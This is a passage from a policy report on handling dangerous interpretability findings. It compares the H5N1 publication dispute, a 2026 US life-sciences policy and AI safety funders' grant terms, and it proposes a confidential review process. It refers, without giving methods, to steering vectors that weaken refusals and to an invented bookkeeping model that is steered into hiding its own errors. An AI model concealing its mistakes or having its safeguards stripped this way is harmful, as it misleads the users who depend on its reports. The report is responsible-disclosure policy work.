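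The government accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, six months after the original request to remove the methods. The promised system for sharing sensitive details was not ready in time for either paper. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that an NIH official was still describing efforts to develop one in late April.

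Fouchier also had to deal with Dutch export control. He told NPR (2012) in April that this was why he had not yet sent *Science* his revised paper, although he and his lawyers believed that the rules exempted basic scientific research. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report that David Heymann, chairman of the UK's Health Protection Agency, told a workshop that the Dutch government had required a licence under European Union law to share some of the results because they were to be left out of the published paper for safety.

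### What carries over to steering

The WHO report's point about familiar methods applies even more strongly to steering. Removing details from a steering paper delays misuse much less than removing them from a flu paper, because someone who works out the missing parts then needs only a downloaded model and a suitable computer, rather than a laboratory, a virus and considerable skill.

The timing of the review is also relevant to interpretability research. The board saw the papers only after the researchers had submitted them, and the delay in publication depended on two editors' willingness to wait. A team working on steering can post a preprint without asking an editor. Gottron and Shea report that *Nature*'s editors have since decided not to consider removing key details from papers, or restricting them to selected readers, in future.

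Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the flu research, argued at the workshop that most oversight should happen at research institutions, long before publication. Ann Arvin, Stanford's dean of research, supported local review but said that university biosafety committees know how to keep an experiment safe but lack training in estimating future threats, and that the local expert is often the person proposing the work. A university reviewing a steering project would have the same difficulty and might have to bring in an outside specialist.

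The board's change of mind is also a reason to question authors before advising them. Between the two votes, the researchers had, among other changes, clarified what their viruses could do. A reviewer of a steering paper could likewise ask at the start whether the method transfers to other models and whether there are easier ways to get the same result. But better information may not produce agreement, since the board still split 12 to 6.

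A system for sharing withheld details has to exist before anyone needs it. For a closed model, a private report to the developer may be enough, but every honest operator of an open-weight model could use the details to protect their system. The flu case was similar, since health laboratories in many countries needed the same information. Sharing details about an open-weight model is harder in one respect, because nobody has a list of the people running it, while health laboratories are fairly easy to identify.

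The Dutch licence matters to authors who plan to share a steering vector with vetted researchers abroad. Where export rules exempt basic or published research, sending the vector privately may require permission even if publishing it openly would not. Countries control different things, so authors should ask their university whether the rules cover a steering vector before sending the file.

The 2011 case for caution applies much less well to steering research. The board feared a pandemic, which either an accident or an attack could have started. A steered model on a researcher's computer cannot escape and infect people, and most steering experiments so far concern small models and mild behaviours. Evidence that would justify withholding a flu paper would therefore seldom justify withholding a paper on steering how much a model flatters its users.

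One of the best arguments for publishing the flu papers was that the virus might acquire the same changes naturally, and health authorities wanted to know what to look for. This argument applies only partly to interpretability research. Models can also hide errors without anyone steering them to do so, and a paper that helps operators detect this has a similar benefit, but a paper that only shows how to weaken refusals does not.

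### The US policy of July 2026

On 29 March 2012, the US government issued a policy on dual-use research in the life sciences. It applied to seven types of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. After several revisions, the government replaced the whole framework on 20 July 2026 with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which defines the research it covers by risk instead of by a list of pathogens.

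The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means research with a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or evade detection, when the result could seriously harm society. If an experiment only might have such an outcome, the government can fund it after a review:

1. The lead researcher assesses the proposal and states in writing whether it falls under the policy.
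2. If it may, a committee at the institution helps the researcher weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan for avoiding the dangerous outcome. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
3. A single national body reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, if possible within 90 days.
4. The institution's committee checks the project at least once a year. Researchers whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and report it within 24 hours.

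Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and their eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project falls outside the policy. Such audits would be useful in AI, where conference ethics review depends mostly on someone noticing a problem. The requirement to stop work and report would help with the unexpected findings that Stanford's review can miss.

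It is too early to judge how well any of this works. The policy gave the government until October to create the national body and gives universities until January 2027 to set up their committees. Meanwhile, an executive order from May 2025 still suspends federally funded research that might fall under the prohibition.

The policy does not cover interpretability research on language models. It applies to the study or use of living organisms, viruses and their products, and counts research as dangerous only if it involves a biological agent. A paper on weakening a chatbot's refusal to discuss pathogens would therefore fall outside the policy, even though the paper might help the people the policy is meant to stop.

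Models trained on genetic data come closer to falling under the policy, because it counts genomics and bioinformatics as life sciences. But it does not prohibit purely computational work, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies in full if researchers then propose to make a dangerous agent that the software designed. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the government set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for such work.

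Even in biology, the government has left most decisions about publication to others. A project's safety plan can include warning the journal before researchers submit a paper, and journals "could consider" stricter review. The 2026 policy recognises that an information hazard can be among the serious harms to society, but it contains no general power to block a paper. This fits the older US principle, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, that fundamental research should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies it. The policy leaves in place separate export regulations that restrict specific items and technical information. It mentions neither model weights nor steering.

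A similar policy for interpretability would need a narrower test than dual use, because nearly every finding about a safety behaviour would count as dual-use. The biology policy requires that experts see more than a trivial chance of the dangerous outcome and that the consequences could be serious. By that standard, research on flattery in a small model would probably be exempt, but a method for making widely used accounting software hide its errors might not be.

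Such a policy would also need to cover research the government doesn't fund. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation, because its policy works mainly through federal grants. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. A similar policy for interpretability would miss much of the research, because AI companies and private funders pay for a large part of it.

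## How funders handle risky findings and withheld details

Private funders can set conditions on research that no government policy covers, and public funders can add conditions to a grant without new legislation. Few funders have published conditions for handling findings that could weaken a safety behaviour. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities, has unusually detailed public documents. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

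### What the Alignment Project asked applicants

UK AISI let applicants propose to study attacks as well as defences. In its *Clarification Questions* (2025), a collection of answers to applicants, it accepted projects on new threats if they were relevant to AI safety and could show potential impact or usefulness. When asked whether applicants would need approval to publish, AISI replied that it would decide any restrictions "on a case-by-case basis", depending on the type of project and its funder, and told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results.

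Deciding case by case is reasonable, since a paper on flattery and a paper on refusals carry very different risks. But AISI didn't list what it would consider, so teams had to apply without knowing whether it might stop them from publishing, or would support them if they wanted to withhold something. The answer mentions sensitive information only in connection with projects backed by venture capital.

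AISI also asked applicants to declare any ethics approval they needed, so that funders could advise whether funding could start before approval. A team researching steering could usually declare none, because its experiments have no human participants.

UK AISI's *Application Guidance* sets out five criteria, all of which a proposal had to pass at the first stage: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Feasibility includes risks, but most applicants would probably take this to mean risks to the project, such as a late hire or a failed experiment. Actionability includes plans for sharing results, so a team that intended to withhold its method might look less useful than one that promised to release everything. None of the criteria covers who could misuse the findings, although each funder in the coalition could add its own criteria.

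The best opportunity to notice a danger came after the first stage, when shortlisted applicants spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a Research Sponsor, an AISI expert who could advise them on methods and potential risks. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel so that they could not argue for projects they had helped to shape. This was fair to other applicants, but it left the decision to people who might never have seen a withheld detail, without a vote from the expert most likely to understand it.

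### What happens to a detail in the application

A team might want to describe a hazardous detail in its application so that the funder can judge the project properly. The *Grant Funding Agreement* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds AISI, shows what could then happen to that detail. The agreement covers only the Alignment Project grants that DSIT pays for.

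The agreement is favourable to publication. It allows recipients of research grants to spend the money on publishing and publicising their results, and no clause makes them get a paper approved first or obliges them to publish everything. The difficulty for a team with something to withhold lies in how several clauses fit together:

1. The application becomes an annex to the signed agreement.
2. The recipient consents to DSIT publishing the whole agreement, with confidential information redacted.
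3. The agreement's own content does not count as confidential information unless it is exempt from disclosure under information law, which includes the Freedom of Information Act.
4. DSIT decides "in its absolute discretion" whether an exemption applies. It can disclose information about the grant without consulting the recipient, although it promises reasonable steps to tell the recipient about a request.

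Marking a paragraph "confidential" therefore doesn't make it confidential. A promise of secrecy in the application would not help much either, because the terms and conditions override the application if the two conflict.

Some exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act might apply. One covers information given in confidence, but relying on it could be circular, because the agreement treats the detail as confidential only if it is already exempt. Another covers ongoing research that is due for publication, if early disclosure would do harm. That protection may lapse when the team publishes its paper, even if the paper leaves the detail out. The exemptions for national security and personal safety might cover a method for getting a model to help with weapons, but would probably not cover one that makes accounting software hide mistakes.

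DSIT officials who understood that a detail was dangerous would presumably look for an exemption that let them withhold it. But the applicant cannot make them use one, and the person who handles a request may know information law well but know nothing about steering vectors.

Findings made during the project are somewhat better protected, because the definition of confidential information includes information developed during the funded work. But the confidentiality clause explicitly binds only the recipient, who must protect DSIT's information. It allows DSIT to disclose the recipient's information to auditors, to other departments and contractors who need it and agree to protect it, and wherever the law requires. A recipient could argue that this list implies DSIT may not disclose the information in other ways, but an explicit promise would be safer.

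DSIT can also publicise the project using any information in the application or the regular progress reports, and the publicity clause has no exception for sensitive material. Another clause gives DSIT a permanent licence to use, publish and pass on whatever the recipient produces, for the purpose of supporting other projects. The recipient keeps ownership, and a licence doesn't by itself oblige anyone to hand over a file. But if the team lists a steering vector among its outputs, DSIT could give it to another project.

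A team that wants to withhold a detail can leave it out and state openly that it has done so. Describing the work as something harmless could make the application materially misleading, in which case DSIT can stop the grant and demand its money back.

An applicant could also ask for different terms, although AISI warned that they were "typically not negotiable". The funding letter has a section for amendments, which DSIT has already used to shorten a notice period. Because the letter takes precedence over the rest of the agreement, a sentence there about withheld details would be much stronger than one in the application. No amendment could remove DSIT's duties under information law. The published template still contains a drafter's query and several broken cross-references, so applicants should read the version they are about to sign. Future grants may also use different wording. The UK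 government's general template, *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), has separate clauses on confidentiality, transparency and statutory duties.

An unsuccessful applicant never signs the agreement, but DSIT may still hold the application, which remains subject to information law. The Freedom of Information Act also covers UK universities, so someone could request a copy held in a university's research office. The simplest protection is not to send the detail, since DSIT can't release a file that neither it nor anyone acting for it has.

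Funders, as well as people who make information requests, may see what an application contains. Any funder in the coalition could review applications, including Anthropic, a member from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft, which joined later. If a team had found a weakness in a closed model, its application might reach the model's developer before the team was ready to report it, or it might reach a competitor. AISI does not explain in its guidance what a company's reviewers may tell their colleagues.

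### How other funders compare

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that it planned to spend about $40 million on 21 research areas over five months of 2025. One area it favoured was the practical use of white-box techniques, including steering and the search for adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model misbehave. Another was finding inputs that lead AI agents to do things their developers had clearly tried to prevent.

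Open Philanthropy's call for proposals sets no rule for withholding or publishing such findings, but its application process was quite well suited to sensitive work. The first stage was a 300-word statement, which is long enough to describe a problem but hardly long enough to explain an attack. For small grants, the next stage was a fuller plan and a short video call, where applicants could explain a delicate point without writing it down. Open Philanthropy was also a private organisation, so freedom of information law didn't apply to it. However, applicants had to trust its staff, because the call for proposals doesn't promise confidentiality.

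The AI Safety Fund, which the AI industry helped to set up, asks applicants for much more. Its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity requires each proposal to include a protocol for identifying and managing "security-sensitive findings", particularly unexpected ones. Applicants must also explain how they will store sensitive results, who will have access to them and what the findings might lead to later. The fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, which also sought ways to make open-weight models harder to tamper with, has the same requirements.

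These rules would suit interpretability with almost no change. The requirement to plan for surprises is especially useful because the 2024 refusal study began as an attempt to find something else. The fund prefers open release but lets applicants justify limited access, and its evaluators assess how well a proposal balances the two. A team that withholds a vector for a good reason could get credit for it. The evaluators also ask how the wider scientific community will validate the findings, so the team would still need some outside checking.

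Such a protocol is weak because the fund approves it before there is anything to manage. The calls do not explain who decides whether a finding is sensitive, or who checks that the researchers follow their plan. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs the fund, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that 11 grantees had received more than $5 million from these and related calls. It is unclear whether any of them has needed its protocol. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems.

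The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another member of the Alignment Project's coalition, has its own templates, the *Basic Research Grant Agreement* and the *Standard Grant Agreement*. Researchers funded by ARIA should check those terms instead of assuming that DSIT's apply. Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency in 2022. This makes it harder for outsiders to obtain withheld details from ARIA, though the Act would still apply to any copy held by a UK university or government department.

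UK AISI's *Grants* describes one of its smaller schemes, the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 for research on subjects such as misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards. The grant agreement sets recipients' duties, and *Grants* includes no separate rule for dangerous findings.

### The calls of 2026

AISI did not expect to run a programme like the Alignment Project in 2026, though it planned other academic grants. In the United States, a new programme called AI Forge made interpretability one of its three priorities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed the programme with the National Science Foundation to bring universities, leading AI companies and government together on national security problems (DARPA, *AI Forge*).

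In June, DARPA asked universities to describe their expertise and told them not to send classified or controlled information (*AI Forge Program*, 2026). DARPA would not release the responses to the public, but it would share them with advisers, including national security representatives from AI companies. Universities therefore knew from the start that outsiders would read their responses, whereas applicants to the Alignment Project had to work this out from several documents.

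AI Forge is a poor fit for research that needs to withhold details. According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, all work must meet the requirements for "Fundamental Research". In US policy, this ordinarily means research whose results are published and shared widely. The programme also expects permissive open-source licences, and DARPA wants participants to share the intellectual property that projects produce.

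A permissive licence lets anyone who has a file copy it and pass it on. If a team shared a vector with all 129 participating institutions listed on the page, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of passing it to someone harmful, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 93 per cent. These licence terms are fine for a new monitoring tool, but a team with a method for weakening an open-weight model would have to keep the method out of what it delivers, or apply elsewhere.

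Another 2026 call, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, offered £12.05 million for research on making AI systems explainable. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, asked for "speculative and high-risk fundamental research", meaning research that might fail. DARPA uses "high-risk" in the same way. An applicant could describe this risk of failure thoroughly without mentioning anyone outside the project, so a funder that wants to know about misuse has to ask about it explicitly.

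Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases open-weight models, came closer to doing so. In August, its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. The company wanted researchers to investigate, among other questions, whether training can improve a model's defensive skills while improving its offensive ones as little as possible. That makes the balance between attackers and defenders a research topic rather than a test applied to each proposal.

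| Call | Sensitive work it covers | Terms for findings | Who may read an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | New threats, if relevant to safety | Publication limits decided case by case | AISI and any funder in the coalition |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Steering and adversarial inputs | No rule in the call | Not specified in the call |
| AI Safety Fund, 2024 | Tests of help with hacking and biological misuse | Protocol for sensitive findings; limited access allowed with a reason | The fund, and other funders if the applicant agrees |
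| AI Forge, 2026 | Interpretability, control and resistance to attack | Fundamental research; open licences expected | The programme's administrator and Governing Council |

### An application for the invented project

Suppose the team with the bookkeeping model has found the honesty direction in an open-weight version and has estimated that full publication would do more harm than good. It now wants a six-month grant to test a defence. None of the four funders in the table has published a complete procedure for this situation, but parts of one exist.

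| Step | What happens | Existing practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The team describes the problem without the model's name or the method | Short first-stage applications | An agreed rule on what the summary may omit |
| Confidential annex | The team puts the method and early results in a separate file | Protocols for storing sensitive results, at the AI Safety Fund | Keeping the file outside the application, with a hash to identify it |
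| Named reviewer | An outside expert inspects the file and repeats the main test | Expert assessment of proposals | Inspection of material that the panel does not see |
| Release decision | The team and funder decide at a milestone what to publish | Payment by milestone | Making the release decision one of the milestones |

The public summary could explain that some bookkeeping models fail to report their own errors, and that the team will test whether clients can detect this. It would not mention steering or a single direction, because that would reveal too much to a specialist. It should state that the team has withheld details for safety and that a reviewer can inspect them. This statement may make readers curious, but without it the summary could mislead the funder.

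The confidential annex would contain the model's name, the example texts, the code, the vector and the early scores. If the team attached it to a DSIT application, it would become part of the agreement, so the team should keep the file and send only a hash that commits them to its contents. A private funder could reasonably receive the file itself if it limited access to one or two people and agreed when to delete it.

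The funder should choose the reviewer, since a team might choose a friend. The team could object to candidates who work for the model's developer, a competitor or a company that operates the model. The reviewer would use the team's computer, in person or remotely, to run the experiment on some new bookkeeping tasks and check whether a simple written instruction makes the model hide errors just as effectively.

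The panel would then receive a short opinion on whether the effect is real, who could use it and whether the planned defence makes sense. The opinion must not contain the steps for producing the effect, because the funder will keep a copy of it. If the funder is a public body, freedom of information law may also cover the reviewer's notes, so these should stay with the team as well.

In the fourth month, the team and the reviewer would recommend what to release, and the funder would agree or ask for changes. If a written instruction works as well as the vector, the team can probably publish in full. If there is no easier route to the misuse but the defence works, the team could publish the defence and a general warning. If there is no easier route and the defence fails, the team might report privately to the developer and set a date to reconsider.

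Payment should depend on the team deciding whether to publish and recording its reasons, whatever it decides. A team that is paid only when a paper appears has a strong incentive to conclude that publication is safe. Milestone payments are already common. For example, Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) allow longer or larger grants to be paid in stages as projects reach milestones.

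DSIT's template also pays by milestone, after the work is complete. Recipients may not change the funded activities on their own, and unsatisfactory progress counts as a breach. A team that stopped an experiment because the results were dangerous could therefore go unpaid or be in breach. DSIT can solve this by changing the measures of success at its reviews, or by altering the project's scope at any time with reasonable notice. It would be better to agree at the start that stopping for safety counts as satisfactory progress, so that a team that makes an alarming discovery doesn't have to worry about salaries.

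### Judging what the funder cannot see

A panel that sees only the public summary has little evidence about the central claim, because a mistaken result could produce almost the same summary as a solid one. The panel can consider the researchers' earlier work, as AISI does, but this favours established groups and shows only that they have been right before. If the panel also accepts weaker evidence whenever a team mentions danger, applicants with weak results have a reason to call them dangerous.

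An invented example shows how much an inspection might help. A funder receives 40 proposals, each for £200,000, that withhold their main result. Ten of the results are real and 30 are mistaken. Funding every proposal would cost £8 million, of which £6 million would go to projects based on a mistake. If reviewers who read only the summaries approved six of the proposals with real results and 12 of those with mistaken ones, two-thirds of the grants would still go to projects based on a mistake.

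If reviewers repeated the experiments and approved nine of the real results and three of the mistaken ones, three-quarters of the grants would go to sound projects. At £5,000 each, the 40 inspections would cost £200,000, the same as a single grant. Reviewers may be less accurate than this with a new technique, but the inspections would be worth their cost even if they prevented only two bad grants. They would also discourage false claims of danger, since a team could no longer avoid scrutiny by making one.

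Reviewers can confirm an effect by repeating the experiment, but they can't check a forecast of misuse that way. A reviewer who thinks that 200 operators could use the vector may be as wrong as the team. Reviewers may also lean towards secrecy, because people will blame them for a harmful release but will hardly notice if useful research never appears. A second reviewer would check the first's judgement, but would also roughly double the risk of a leak. That added risk seems acceptable for a mild hazard, but harder to accept when the details could help with a weapon.

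Sometimes the funder can avoid the problem by paying for a version of the project whose details it can see. The team could develop its defence on flattery in a public model, where the steering methods are already well known, and publish all of that work. It would then test the defence privately on the honesty direction. The funder would lose some certainty, since a defence that works for flattery may fail for honesty, but it could judge nearly all of the work as usual.

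Funders can also compare applications, which the teams applying to them cannot do. If two teams independently report the same direction in the same model, it is probably easier to find than either team believed, and publishing it would probably give fewer people a capability they lacked. With the teams' permission, the funder could introduce them so that they make a joint decision about release. The funder could do this only if someone had inspected both files, because carefully written public summaries might not reveal that the projects were the same.
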